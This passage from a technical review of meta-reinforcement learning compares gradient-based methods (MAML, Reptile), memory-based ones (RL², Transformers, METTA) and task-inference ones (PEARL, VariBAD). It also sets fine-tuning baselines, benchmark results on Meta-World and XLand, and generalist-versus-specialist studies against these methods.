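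The meta-trained policies adapted well after one update and continued to improve with more. A policy pretrained jointly on the same tasks and then fine-tuned adapted much more slowly, and sometimes did worse than one starting from random weights. For forward and backward running, the vanishing joint gradient may explain why joint pretraining helped so little.

At test time, an engineer can repeat the same inner update for as long as new data comes in. Beck and colleagues regard this as the approach's main strength, since the inner loop has the same convergence guarantees as an ordinary policy-gradient method, even on a task unlike any in training. They add that these guarantees are weak, because estimated gradients are noisy and a single step can make the policy worse. Averaging over many episodes reduces the noise, but meta-RL is meant to adapt with few episodes.

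Exploration causes a second difficulty. The initial policy's actions determine the data for the inner update, so an exact outer gradient includes a term that credits those actions for the later improvement. Beck and colleagues report that many implementations omit this term. Leaving it out biases the gradient, but including it often does more harm because the term is so noisy. A robot chef trained without it gets no direct credit for opening a cupboard in its first attempts, even if what it finds there would greatly improve the update.

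Some variants adapt only a small set of parameters. One updates the last layer, and another, CAVIA, keeps all the weights fixed and updates a short vector that the policy receives as an extra input. Adapting fewer parameters makes the policy less likely to overfit to a few episodes.

#### Reptile

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method called Reptile. It draws a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary gradient steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the initial weights part of the way there:

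$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$$

Reptile needs no second derivatives and no separate batch of data to score the adapted policy. With one inner step ($k = 1$), its average update is proportional to the average gradient of all the tasks, so it is equivalent to joint training. In the two-loss example, the starting point Reptile finds is 0.6 with one inner step, about 0.45 with two and 0.20 with five. As $k$ grows, it approaches 0, the midpoint of the two optima. This agrees with an informal argument in the paper that Reptile moves toward weights close to an optimal solution of each task.

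Nichol and colleagues also compare the methods through an approximation that holds for small step sizes. In this approximation, each update combines the joint-training gradient with a second direction, which increases the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next. The weight on the second direction relative to the first is $2\alpha$ for MAML and $\alpha$ for first-order MAML, both with a single inner step, and $\alpha/2$ for Reptile with two steps. The starting points in the example follow the same order, with MAML at −0.6, first-order MAML at 0, Reptile at 0.45 and joint training at 0.6.

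Their experiments on recognising handwritten characters fit this analysis. Two-step Reptile learned noticeably worse than the corresponding first-order MAML, but it gained more from additional inner steps. In RL, however, Nichol and colleagues had obtained only negative results with Reptile, which they attributed to joint training being a strong baseline. Beck and colleagues point to later work in which taking no inner steps was preferable when there were few training tasks or little data for adaptation. This amounts to training on many tasks and then fine-tuning, as Mandi and colleagues do.

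### Keeping the evidence in memory

A policy with memory can adapt while all its weights stay fixed. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The network's inputs are the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag $d$ that equals 1 when an episode has just ended. The states and actions provide information about the dynamics, and the rewards provide information about the goal. The flag lets the network distinguish a state change caused by a reset from one caused by its last action.

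The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new trial begins with a new task. If it reset after every episode, the robot would lose what it had learned and do no better than the memoryless policy in the earlier ten-episode example.

The outer loop is a standard RL algorithm that treats the whole trial as one long episode. An early step that yields no immediate reward can still increase the trial's total reward by making later rewards possible, so training can teach the policy to explore without a special exploration term. The name RL² refers to two nested levels of learning, in which a slow RL algorithm sets the weights and the trained network then learns quickly through its hidden state.

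Duan and colleagues tested how close RL² comes to optimal play on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, RL² won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a rule derived from the Bayes-optimal solution, and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² won 439 times and the Gittins index won 464. They then trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it did as well as the index. The network's memory was therefore good enough for the task, and the shortfall came from the RL in the outer loop.

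The discount factor makes long trials even harder. Duan and colleagues applied a discount factor of 0.99 across the whole trial, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Training therefore gives little incentive for exploration that increases reward only several episodes later.

The policy also learns a way of adapting that fits the trials it trained on. In another experiment, an agent searched small mazes for a target, with two attempts at each maze during training. Its average path fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. When it had five attempts, the later ones took about 43 to 44 steps. Sometimes the agent also failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

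#### Transformers and the length of the context

A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step, however long the trial has lasted, but it has to compress everything into a hidden state of fixed size. A Transformer instead stores an entry for each earlier step and retrieves from all of them through attention. The current step produces a query $q$, each stored step has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

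$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

Attention lets a single informative timestep from three episodes ago directly influence the next action. Beck and colleagues report that it also seems to help with tasks outside the training distribution.

However, each new step has more entries to search than the one before. In a trial of ten 500-step episodes, attention over the full history makes about 12.5 million query–key comparisons in each layer, and doubling the number of episodes quadruples this. Many agents limit the computation by keeping only a fixed number of recent steps. The policy then has no access to anything older, even if the robot found its goal in those earlier steps.

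Several recent large systems, including Grigsby and colleagues' AMAGO-2, use transformers as memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the development of increasingly complex memory-based agents from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The additions include an automated curriculum, which selects suitable training tasks as the agent improves, and distillation, in which a new network learns from an already trained one.

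Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, try to avoid the cost of a long context by splitting the memory in two. Within an episode, the memory is itself a small network with weights $M$. At each step it takes a gradient step towards reproducing the current value from the current key, and the agent then reads it with the query:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_M\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|f_M(k_t) - v_t\big\|^2, \qquad \text{output} = f_{M_t}(q_t)$$

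At the end of each episode, the agent stores the last output as a summary and resets the memory to its learned starting weights. In later episodes, it attends only to these summaries. A trial of ten 500-step episodes then needs 22,500 comparisons with summaries, plus a fixed amount of computation per step for the inner memory, instead of 12.5 million comparisons with individual steps.

This design combines memory with MAML's idea of learning a good starting point for gradient steps. The outer loop, PPO, learns that starting point by differentiating through the inner gradient steps. But the inner steps only store associations and do not directly optimize reward, so they can begin with the first observation instead of waiting for a batch of episodes.

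Najar and colleagues tested METTA in mazes that give a reward only at the goal. After 1.5 million training steps, METTA covered 45% of the accessible maze, while TrMRL, which applies attention to individual steps, covered 33%. TrMRL also visited exactly the same places in consecutive episodes, so having earlier failures in its context had not led it to search elsewhere. When the researchers switched off METTA's inner updates, its success in the mazes dropped sharply. The same change made little difference on Meta-World's ML10 tasks, where the agent can see the goal and only has to recognise the kind of task.

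These results are better evidence that METTA learns efficiently than that Transformers can't learn to explore, because they come from a short training run in which the competing methods used their default settings.

Robotics researchers increasingly use the term in-context learning for adaptation with fixed weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, count people's demonstrations and corrections as context, along with the robot's own history. They stress that where a system stores new information affects how long it lasts and how it resets. Clearing the context removes everything the robot learned about the current task and leaves its skills intact. A fine-tuned policy, by contrast, carries its changed weights into the next task.

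#### Learning from logged training histories

Algorithm Distillation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, trains a Transformer to adapt without training it by RL. An ordinary RL algorithm first learns many tasks separately, and the researchers save its complete history on each, from the poor early episodes to the competent late ones. The Transformer then learns to predict each action in these histories from the steps before it. Because the RL algorithm improves over the course of each history, the Transformer must reproduce that improvement to predict well. On a new task, it repeatedly predicts what a slightly better learner would do next, takes that action and adds the result to its context.

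The context has to span several episodes because a single episode doesn't show any improvement. A full history may contain thousands of episodes, too many to fit, but researchers can drop most of them. If they keep every tenth episode, for example, the learner in the training data improves ten times as fast. The method is convenient when such logs already exist, but otherwise researchers have to do all the original training runs first. It also imitates how the source algorithm explored, whereas RL²'s outer loop can find a better way to explore.

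### Inferring a task variable

In a multi-task policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, an engineer supplies the task label $z$. PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), keeps this form but uses a second network, the encoder, to estimate $z$ from experience.

#### The product of Gaussians

The encoder reads transitions one at a time. A transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each one, the encoder outputs a Gaussian, or bell curve, over possible values of $z$, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. PEARL multiplies these curves together. The product is again a Gaussian, with

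$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

Suppose one transition gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and another gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The combined variance is $1/(2+1) = 0.33$, and the mean is $2/3$, which is closer to the more certain estimate.

The order of the transitions makes no difference to the product. Rakelly and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because a collection of transitions is enough to identify an MDP, whatever their order. But the formula treats every transition as independent evidence, so a hundred nearly identical steps cut the variance to a hundredth of its value for one step, although they add little information. The encoder can learn to compensate by making each curve wider.

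#### Training with a Bellman term and a KL term

PEARL builds on SAC, with $z$ as an extra input to the policy and the critic. The critic minimises the squared Bellman error, the gap between its estimate and the bootstrapped target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a,z) - (r + \gamma \bar V(s',z))\big)^2\Big], \qquad z \sim q(z \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the set of transitions given to the encoder, $q$ is the resulting Gaussian and $\bar V$ is a slowly changing copy of the value estimate. The encoder learns from this same error, together with a penalty

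$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The Bellman term trains the encoder to keep information about the task that helps predict returns. The KL term penalizes departures from a standard Gaussian, which discourages the encoder from keeping information that doesn't help. For a single number $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is about 0.44 in the example above, and zero for an encoder that reveals nothing about the task because it always outputs the standard Gaussian. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to raise the policy's returns directly, or to reconstruct states and rewards, but found that training it through the critic worked better.

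The method draws two separate batches of data for each task. The policy and critic train on a batch from the entire replay buffer. The encoder's batch comes only from recent experience, because at test time the encoder will have to interpret data from the current policy. Results got much worse when Rakelly and colleagues gave the encoder old data too.

On six families of simulated locomotion tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than MAML, RL² and a refinement of MAML. Its final returns were 50% to 100% higher in five of the six families.

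#### One guess for each episode

At test time, PEARL first draws a value of $z$ from the standard Gaussian and acts on it for a whole episode. The encoder uses the resulting transitions to update the estimate of $z$, and PEARL draws a new value from it for the next episode. Each draw acts as a hypothesis about the task. Holding it for a full episode lets the robot carry out a coherent plan, such as walking all the way to a possible goal. Randomly varying single actions would instead make it wander near the start. In a test with goals hidden on a semicircle, PEARL began to find new goals after about five episodes on average. A version with a single best estimate in place of the Gaussian failed because it could not vary its hypothesis. Both versions used more informative rewards in training than at test time.

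However, the robot can't drop a wrong hypothesis partway through an episode. If the walking robot's episodes last 200 steps and PEARL starts with the wrong direction, it loses a point at every step until the episode ends, even though the first reward reveals the right direction. On the semicircle, PEARL heads for one place at a time instead of searching along the arc. The published scores don't include the resulting losses because Rakelly and colleagues count only the episodes after the first two.

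#### A belief that changes at every step

VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL) removes this delay. A recurrent encoder updates a Gaussian over the task variable after each transition. The policy receives the Gaussian's mean and variance along with the state, instead of a single sample. It can therefore behave differently when the task is uncertain, as a Bayes-optimal policy does, and the walking robot can turn round after its first step.

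The encoder trains together with a decoder, a network that has to predict rewards and next states from $z$. At every step $t$ they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau \mid z)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is the experience so far and $\tau$ also includes what happens later. Because the decoder has to predict the future as well as the past, a good $z$ must describe the task and not merely summarise what the robot has seen. The KL term compares each belief with the one before, which discourages changes that the new transition doesn't justify. The policy trains separately with an on-policy algorithm such as PPO, and the decoder plays no part at test time.

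This training signal becomes weak when rewards are rare. In Najar and colleagues' mazes, VariBAD improved slowly, and they suggest that its belief had little information to draw on until the agent first reached the goal. Each step without a reward does rule out one possible goal location, but a decoder that always predicts zero reward is right almost everywhere in such a maze, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to keep track of the locations it has ruled out.

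### Data, speed and unfamiliar tasks

To compare how fast the methods adapt, suppose the walking robot earns +1 or −1 per step in 200-step episodes, and one reward is enough to reveal the direction. A specialist earns +1 on every step. The last column below shows how much less return each method earns, on average, than the specialist before it first changes its behaviour. These figures assume that training has gone perfectly and that MAML starts undecided and uses 40 episodes per update, as it does for the ant.

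| Method | Usual training data | First change of behaviour | Average return lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Fresh experience, before and after each inner update | After a batch of episodes | 8,000 |
| PEARL | Mostly replayed experience | After one episode | 200 |
| VariBAD | Fresh experience for the policy | After one step | 1 |
| RL² | Fresh experience | After one step | 1 |

MAML's batch is much larger than such a simple task needs. The ranking still holds for other tasks where a few observations are enough.

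PEARL needs less training data mainly because it reuses old experience, and less because of its task variable. This was hard to see in 2019, because Rakelly and colleagues could not get reasonable results from a recurrent policy trained off-policy. They suspected that the causes were a mismatch between old and new data and the difficulty of learning from whole trajectories. AMAGO-2 has since combined a Transformer memory with a replay buffer, so memory-based methods no longer depend on fresh experience. MAML is harder to train on old experience, because its inner policy gradient needs data collected by the policy it is about to update.

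Policies with memory tend to adapt faster than MAML on tasks like those in training, but MAML tends to do better on tasks outside the training distribution. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef. A policy with memory may learn not to touch a hot surface after one burn, while MAML may need several burns before its gradient is accurate enough. But if no training kitchen had a stove, the policy with memory will probably never learn to use one, whereas MAML can learn with enough data.

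PEARL's task estimate becomes more certain with every transition, even when the new task resembles nothing in training, because each transition adds a positive amount to $1/\sigma^2$. PEARL then settles on some value of $z$ and repeats the corresponding behaviour. VariBAD's belief need not narrow in this way, but its policy still has only the skills it learned from the training tasks.

A policy can also adapt quickly through a memory or a task variable, then continue with ordinary weight updates when the fast method stops helping. Beck and colleagues list several methods that do this. The weight updates take as many episodes as any other fine-tuning, and they can erase the ability to adapt quickly, which the outer loop needed so much data to learn.

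## Adapting to kinds of task never seen in training

In most experiments in which meta-trained policies adapted quickly, the new tasks were variants of the old ones. For example, a simulated robot that had practised running at many speeds had to run at another speed. A policy can pass such a test by recognising which variant it faces and adjusting a behaviour it already has. Adjusting an existing behaviour is not enough when a robot that can pick up cups has to press buttons.

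Mandi and colleagues suspected that these easy tests had made meta-RL look better than it was. In image recognition, where researchers test on classes of object that never appeared in training, pretraining followed by fine-tuning had already matched more complex meta-learning methods. A few earlier comparisons in RL had also found that fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better. Mandi and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with more distinct tasks and with policies that take images as input.

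### Fine-tuning against meta-RL

They compared multi-task pretraining and fine-tuning with Reptile, which also updates the weights at test time, and with PEARL and RL², which do not.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Meta-RL methods tested | Practice on each held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 levels | Reptile, RL² | 2 million steps |
| RLBench | 10 robot-arm tasks | 1, in each of five splits | Reptile, PEARL | Up to two demonstrations, then the policy's own attempts |
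| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | Reptile, PEARL | 100,000 steps |

In Coinrun, one of the Procgen games, a character avoids obstacles to reach a gold coin. The levels differ only in layout and colour, so this is the easiest of the three tests. After 100 million steps of pretraining, the fine-tuned multi-task policy learned new levels fastest and reached the highest scores, whatever the number of training levels. The multi-task policy did better with more training levels, both before and after fine-tuning. Reptile improved on the new levels but still trailed the multi-task policy.

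RL² did not improve on the new levels, even though it did well on the training levels. When trained on 10,000 levels, it averaged a reward of 7.8 on them, slightly above the multi-task policy's 7.5 and well above Reptile's 5.3. A likely reason is that training on Coinrun gives a policy little incentive to use its memory of earlier attempts, since the goal and the controls are the same in every level and the screen shows the nearby obstacles.

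RLBench is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with a camera, which is rewarded only for completing the task. Mandi and colleagues took 11 tasks and held out one of five at a time: taking the lid off a saucepan, pushing a button, picking up and lifting an object, picking up a cup, or turning on a lamp. The policy trained on the other ten, with five demonstrations of each. Without any demonstration of the held-out task, the fine-tuned policy did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or a policy trained from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped the policy trained from scratch a good deal but helped the pretrained ones less.

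Some of these held-out tasks overlapped with what the multi-task policy had learned in training. Before any fine-tuning, it pushed the button in 63% of attempts and picked up the cup in 36%. It almost never turned on the lamp, and it never removed the lid or completed the lifting task.

On Atari, where the games have little in common, pretraining did not reliably help. Training from scratch was competitive on all five test games (Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms Pacman and Beam Rider). Reptile pretrained on ten games had a clear advantage on Assault but did worse than training from scratch on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider. Transferring only the image-processing layers worked about as well as transferring the whole network, which suggests that the games had little useful knowledge in common. Pretraining was also short, with one million steps spread over ten games. That is 100,000 steps per game,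 no more than the policy then received on each test game.

### Why PEARL's encoder had nothing to learn

On RLBench, PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained policies and then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different from one another that the policy could tell them apart without the encoder.

PEARL's training loss makes this easy to see. Suppose the observation $s$ alone reveals the task. The critic can then predict the return from $s$ and the action $a$, and it reaches the lowest possible Bellman error while ignoring the task variable $z$. The KL penalty, meanwhile, is zero only if the encoder outputs a standard Gaussian. The total loss is therefore lowest when

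$$q(z \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(0,1) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

An encoder trained to this point gives the same output for any experience. On a new task, the robot's behaviour therefore stays the same no matter how many transitions it collects. By contrast, the forward and backward walking tasks look identical, so the critic cannot predict returns without $z$.

As a check, Mandi and colleagues trained the methods to push buttons of ten colours and tested them on five other colours. PEARL adapted to these variants without changing its weights. This only weakly supports the explanation, because all the methods could push the new buttons at the first attempt.

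When the PEARL policy was fine-tuned on three of the unseen Atari games, it learned about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile policies. PEARL's pretrained weights were therefore a good enough starting point, but the policy needed weight updates on the new task to adapt.

### How much practice fine-tuning received

The fine-tuned policies had far more practice than meta-RL normally allows. In Coinrun, 256 copies of the game each ran for 256 steps before every round of updates, so the weights first changed after 65,536 steps, and two million steps allowed about 30 rounds. Meta-World gives a meta-RL policy ten episodes of 500 steps, or 5,000 steps, to adapt. At 50 steps per second, a real robot would need about 11 hours to take two million steps and less than two minutes to take 5,000. RL² also had two million steps in Coinrun, but its training had prepared it to improve over only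 a few episodes.

The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. Mandi and colleagues tested RL² only in Coinrun, because the base algorithms for RLBench and Atari were off-policy, so they never tested a policy with recurrent memory on tasks that differed in kind. Reptile was the only meta-RL method in all three tests, and its inventors had already found negative results with it in RL. Mandi and colleagues make a strong case for fine-tuning when a new task allows plenty of practice, and they are right that meta-RL studies should include it as a baseline. But their results provide little evidence about what a good memory-based policy could do in ten episodes. They also acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few to learn representations that adapt well.

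*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) used 154 variants of three simulated robots, made by changing the mass, limb length, joint range or friction. Each method had to copy an expert on a new variant from a few recorded episodes. With one recording, first-order MAML imitated the expert more accurately than a policy pretrained on the standard robot and then fine-tuned. With 25 or 50 recordings, the two were equally accurate. A policy pretrained by imitation on the same varied data as MAML, without meta-learning, did best overall, so the variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the meta-learning algorithm. However, the tests used variants of the same robots rather than new kinds of task, and a policy that copies an expert does not have to explore.

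### Held-out tasks in Meta-World

ML10 and ML45 test this more directly, because the policy has only a few episodes to adapt and the five held-out tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. Yu and colleagues reported these success rates, in percent.

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
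| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

RL² learned the ML10 training tasks well but succeeded less than half as often on the held-out ones. MAML had about the same success rate on the training and held-out tasks of ML45, mostly because it learned the training tasks poorly. PEARL scored higher on ML45's held-out tasks than on its training tasks, presumably because the five held-out tasks are easier. These figures overstate performance, since Yu and colleagues averaged each run's highest success rate during training.

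There are only five held-out tasks, so each accounts for 20 percentage points of the average. A policy could score 40% by always succeeding at two tasks and always failing at the other three. The table also doesn't clearly show whether training on 45 tasks is better than training on ten, because ML10 and ML45 hold out different tasks. MAML's held-out score is higher on ML45 than on ML10, while RL²'s is slightly lower.

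*Meta-World+* reran MAML and RL² on both sets with ten random seeds. With the newer V2 rewards, it found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on held-out tasks. RL² did much worse with the original V1 rewards, probably because it receives the raw rewards as inputs and their scale varies so much. MAML performed about equally well with either version, and its performance hardly changed with the number of training tasks, from ML10 through the intermediate ML25 to ML45. The paper describes the overall results as modest and calls for benchmarks that fill the gap between variants of a single task and a small collection of very different ones.

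Results from 2026 are better, but not uniformly. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses stored data for training and trains its encoder to predict how its own summary of the situation will change over time. This raised success on both the training and the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45, but entirely new tasks remained difficult for every method compared. Unlike in the MAML result, more diverse training tasks improved held-out performance.

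Najar and colleagues report a success rate above 50% for METTA on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of competing methods in the same experiments. These results are not directly comparable with earlier scores, because their policies receive the goal coordinates, which *Meta-World+* replaces with zeros, and a test trial allows up to 25 episodes instead of ten adaptation episodes. As in the maze experiments, careful tuning of the competing methods or longer training might narrow the gap.

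METTA uses its experience on the new tasks. Without the memory that carries information between episodes, its held-out success on ML10 stayed at around 30%. With either of two other recurrent memories within each episode, it learned the training tasks well but did much worse on the held-out ones, so training scores again predicted adaptation poorly.

It is harder to tell what METTA learns from this experience. When Najar and colleagues plotted its internal summaries, held-out tasks lay close to the related training tasks that the benchmark includes by design. A policy could therefore do well by finding the most similar training task and applying the behaviour learned there to the new object. That is more than recognising a variant of a training task, but it need not involve learning any new movement.

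### The Adaptive Agent

The strongest evidence that broad training can produce adaptation comes from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a policy called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. AdA receives first-person camera images and a description of its goal, and it gets a reward only when the goal is satisfied.

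The tasks are difficult because the agent may not be able to see their rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. If the goal requires a purple cube, the agent has to discover which objects to combine. A wrong combination can destroy an object the agent needs, and it then has to wait for the next attempt. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory, as in RL². Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent had one to six attempts at each task during training.

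Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team selected tasks in two ways. One method compares the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing, and rejects tasks where the two scores don't meet certain conditions. The other keeps an archive of tasks where the agent seems to have the most room for improvement, and returns to them more often. It measures room for improvement on the last attempt only, which favours tasks the agent has not yet learned to solve even after several tries.

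After training, AdA solved held-out tasks that people had written by hand, within minutes and without any change to its weights. It tried combinations in its first attempts, found a solution, and then refined it. It adapted on a similar timescale to human players who had practised in the same world. Performance improved with a larger network, a longer memory and richer training tasks. Varied tasks were not enough without a suitable memory, since a plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world while versions with attention succeeded.

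According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a single training run in XLand takes five weeks, which puts it out of reach of most academic groups, and XLand is not public. The paper introduces a much faster grid world with the same kind of rules so that others can study meta-RL on large task sets.

AdA's held-out tasks combine familiar objects, goals and types of rule in ways that never occurred in training. If a world has 30 kinds of object, and each rule turns a pair of different objects into a single one, there are 435 pairs and therefore 13,050 possible rules. There are more than $10^{18}$ ways to choose five of them. An agent that has learned how to test one rule can apply the same procedure to all of these, but it would not know how to open a door if its training world contained none.

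This puts AdA between the two cases that Mandi and colleagues distinguish. Its tasks differ by more than a variant with different friction or running speed, because they can require entirely different sequences of actions. But its training covered all the parts, and the skill that transfers is a method of experimenting. Meta-World has too few tasks to teach such a method in the same way, and its tasks require new physical movements.

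### Varying the world and the reward together

A large number of possible tasks does not by itself show that the tasks are varied. In their 2026 work on zero-shot RL, Grigsby and colleagues use ColorGrid, in which an agent moves around a grid and has to find the square with the highest reward. Shuffling the squares changes where each move leads, and every square can have any reward. Even this toy problem has more than $10^{120}$ layouts on a 9 by 9 grid, vastly more than the number of tasks in XLand 2.0.

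In this example, the researchers varied layouts and rewards separately, training an off-policy version of RL² on different numbers of each and testing it over six episodes. Adding more layouts or more reward functions helped, but the gap between training and held-out tasks closed only when both were diverse. With few reward functions, the policy specialized in those rewards and adapted badly to others, and adding layouts did not correct this.

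This is a practical problem because environments are becoming cheap to generate, while good reward functions remain hard to write. Grigsby and colleagues therefore combine meta-RL with a behaviour foundation model, a policy that learns to pursue many possible rewards without being given any of them. The model describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and practises rewards of the form

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$$

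for many different weightings $z$. On a new task, it finds the weighting that best fits the rewards it has observed and follows the corresponding behaviour:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

Suppose the features are forward speed and sideways speed. If the robot earns −1 when it moves forward at speed 1, and 0 when it moves sideways, then $z^* = (-1, 0)$ and it should walk backward. Engineers did not have to include walking backward in the training rewards. However, the robot could not adapt to a reward for keeping its body level, because neither feature measures that.

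Behaviour foundation models failed when the layout of the grid also varied, because they could not identify it. The combined method, MetaBFM, adds a network that infers the layout from recent experience, and it also trains on whatever reward functions are available. It matched ordinary meta-RL on tasks like those in training and could also adapt to reward functions outside the training set.

In a related experiment, a simulated humanoid had to follow recorded human motions under varying wind and gravity. Outside the training range, the error in joint position was 194.7 for a model trained without this variation, 151.6 for one trained with it, and 145.9 for one that also inferred the current conditions. Most of the improvement therefore came from the varied training. Inferring the conditions helped more within the training range, where it reduced the error from 132.7 to 121.5.

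### In-context RL across many domains

Some recent systems collect training tasks from many existing simulators instead of generating them in one world. *Vintix II* (2026) trains a Transformer on several domains and tests it on 46 held-out tasks from ten of those domains. With a few expert demonstrations in its context, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's score in driving, 78% and 92% in two simulators of building energy use, and 100% in a set of industrial control problems. On the five held-out tasks of ML45, its normalised return was 8.2% higher than REGENT's, an earlier model that also adapts from demonstrations.

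A demonstration makes a new task much easier, because it shows the policy both what the task is and how to do it. *Vintix II* therefore also tests the model with an initially empty context, so that it has to learn from its own attempts. For Meta-World, this second test uses held-out goal positions in familiar tasks, as in ML1, so it can show that the model finds a new goal, but not that it learns a new kind of manipulation without a demonstration.

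Language models also gain breadth from pretraining. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model over repeated episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on other games, including Mastermind and a maze. The test games have different rules and need different strategies, so a fixed policy from the training games would not work. But the model has probably read about Mastermind during pretraining, so much of its knowledge of the game may come from text. The test can still measure whether RL improves the use of feedback across episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that, without precise measures, it is hard to say how far the abilities of large models amount to meta-learning.

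### How many tasks, and how varied

The evidence does not support a single minimum number of training tasks. When tasks differ in only one parameter, such as the position of a goal on a semicircle, about 40 training tasks were enough for nearly optimal adaptation. Training on 10 to 45 kinds of robot-arm task gave success rates of roughly 30% to 40% on new kinds in the earlier experiments and just over 50% in METTA's more favourable setting. *XLand-MiniGrid* puts the number of tasks needed for generalisation in the thousands, and AdA drew its training tasks from a far larger pool. None of these experiments increased the number of distinct manipulation skills from tens to thousands while holding everything else fixed, so the number needed for reliable adaptation in manipulation is unknown.

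The kind of variety in the training tasks matters at least as much as the number of tasks. RL² did not learn to adapt even after training on 10,000 Coinrun levels, whereas AdA trained on tasks that could not be solved reliably without remembering earlier attempts. Training tasks have to contain something hidden that the policy can discover by acting. They also have to vary in every respect in which the test tasks will vary, as the ColorGrid experiments showed for layouts and rewards. Finally, they need enough in common for a method of exploring, or a set of smaller skills, to carry over to new combinations.

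Building such a task set is not justified for a robot that must handle only two or three unfamiliar skills. If the robot can practise each skill for hours in simulation, the evidence better supports pretraining on whatever related tasks are available and then fine-tuning. Meta-RL has the stronger case when the robot will face many new combinations of familiar elements and has only a few attempts at each.

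## Generalists and specialists measured side by side

Engineers who know in advance which tasks a robot will face can train one shared policy or a separate policy for each task. Several recent studies did both and compared the results. Some generalists outperformed the specialists and others did much worse, but the studies also differed in what the policies could observe and how much experience and how many updates they received.

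### A large critic shared by many tasks

The best result for generalists comes from Nauman and colleagues, who trained agents by RL from scratch, without demonstrations. Their method, BRC ("bigger, regularized, categorical"), changes SAC in three ways. The critic is much larger, with normalization layers and shortcut connections that keep its training stable. The critic also learns by classifying returns into bins, after the agent has rescaled each task's rewards by the largest return seen on that task so far. Each task has an embedding of 32 numbers, which the agent appends to its observation.

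The critic's loss adjusts each task's embedding during training, along with the network's weights, whereas a one-hot label stays fixed. Tasks that call for similar value estimates can therefore end up with similar embeddings. In an experiment with 12 robot bodies, the embeddings of tasks for similar bodies formed clusters. The generalist always receives the embedding of its current task, so it never has to infer the task.

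The experiments cover 283 tasks, but each set of tasks has its own generalist policy. For example, one is for the 50 Meta-World tasks, one is for 20 tasks with a simulated humanoid, and one is for a robot hand that manipulates 85 objects. Of the 283 tasks, 56 appear only in tests of transfer.

The generalists matched or beat specialists trained with the same method, and they also beat earlier single-task agents. The result depended on the method, though. When Nauman and colleagues trained ordinary SAC on many tasks at once, it scored lower on average than separate SAC agents.

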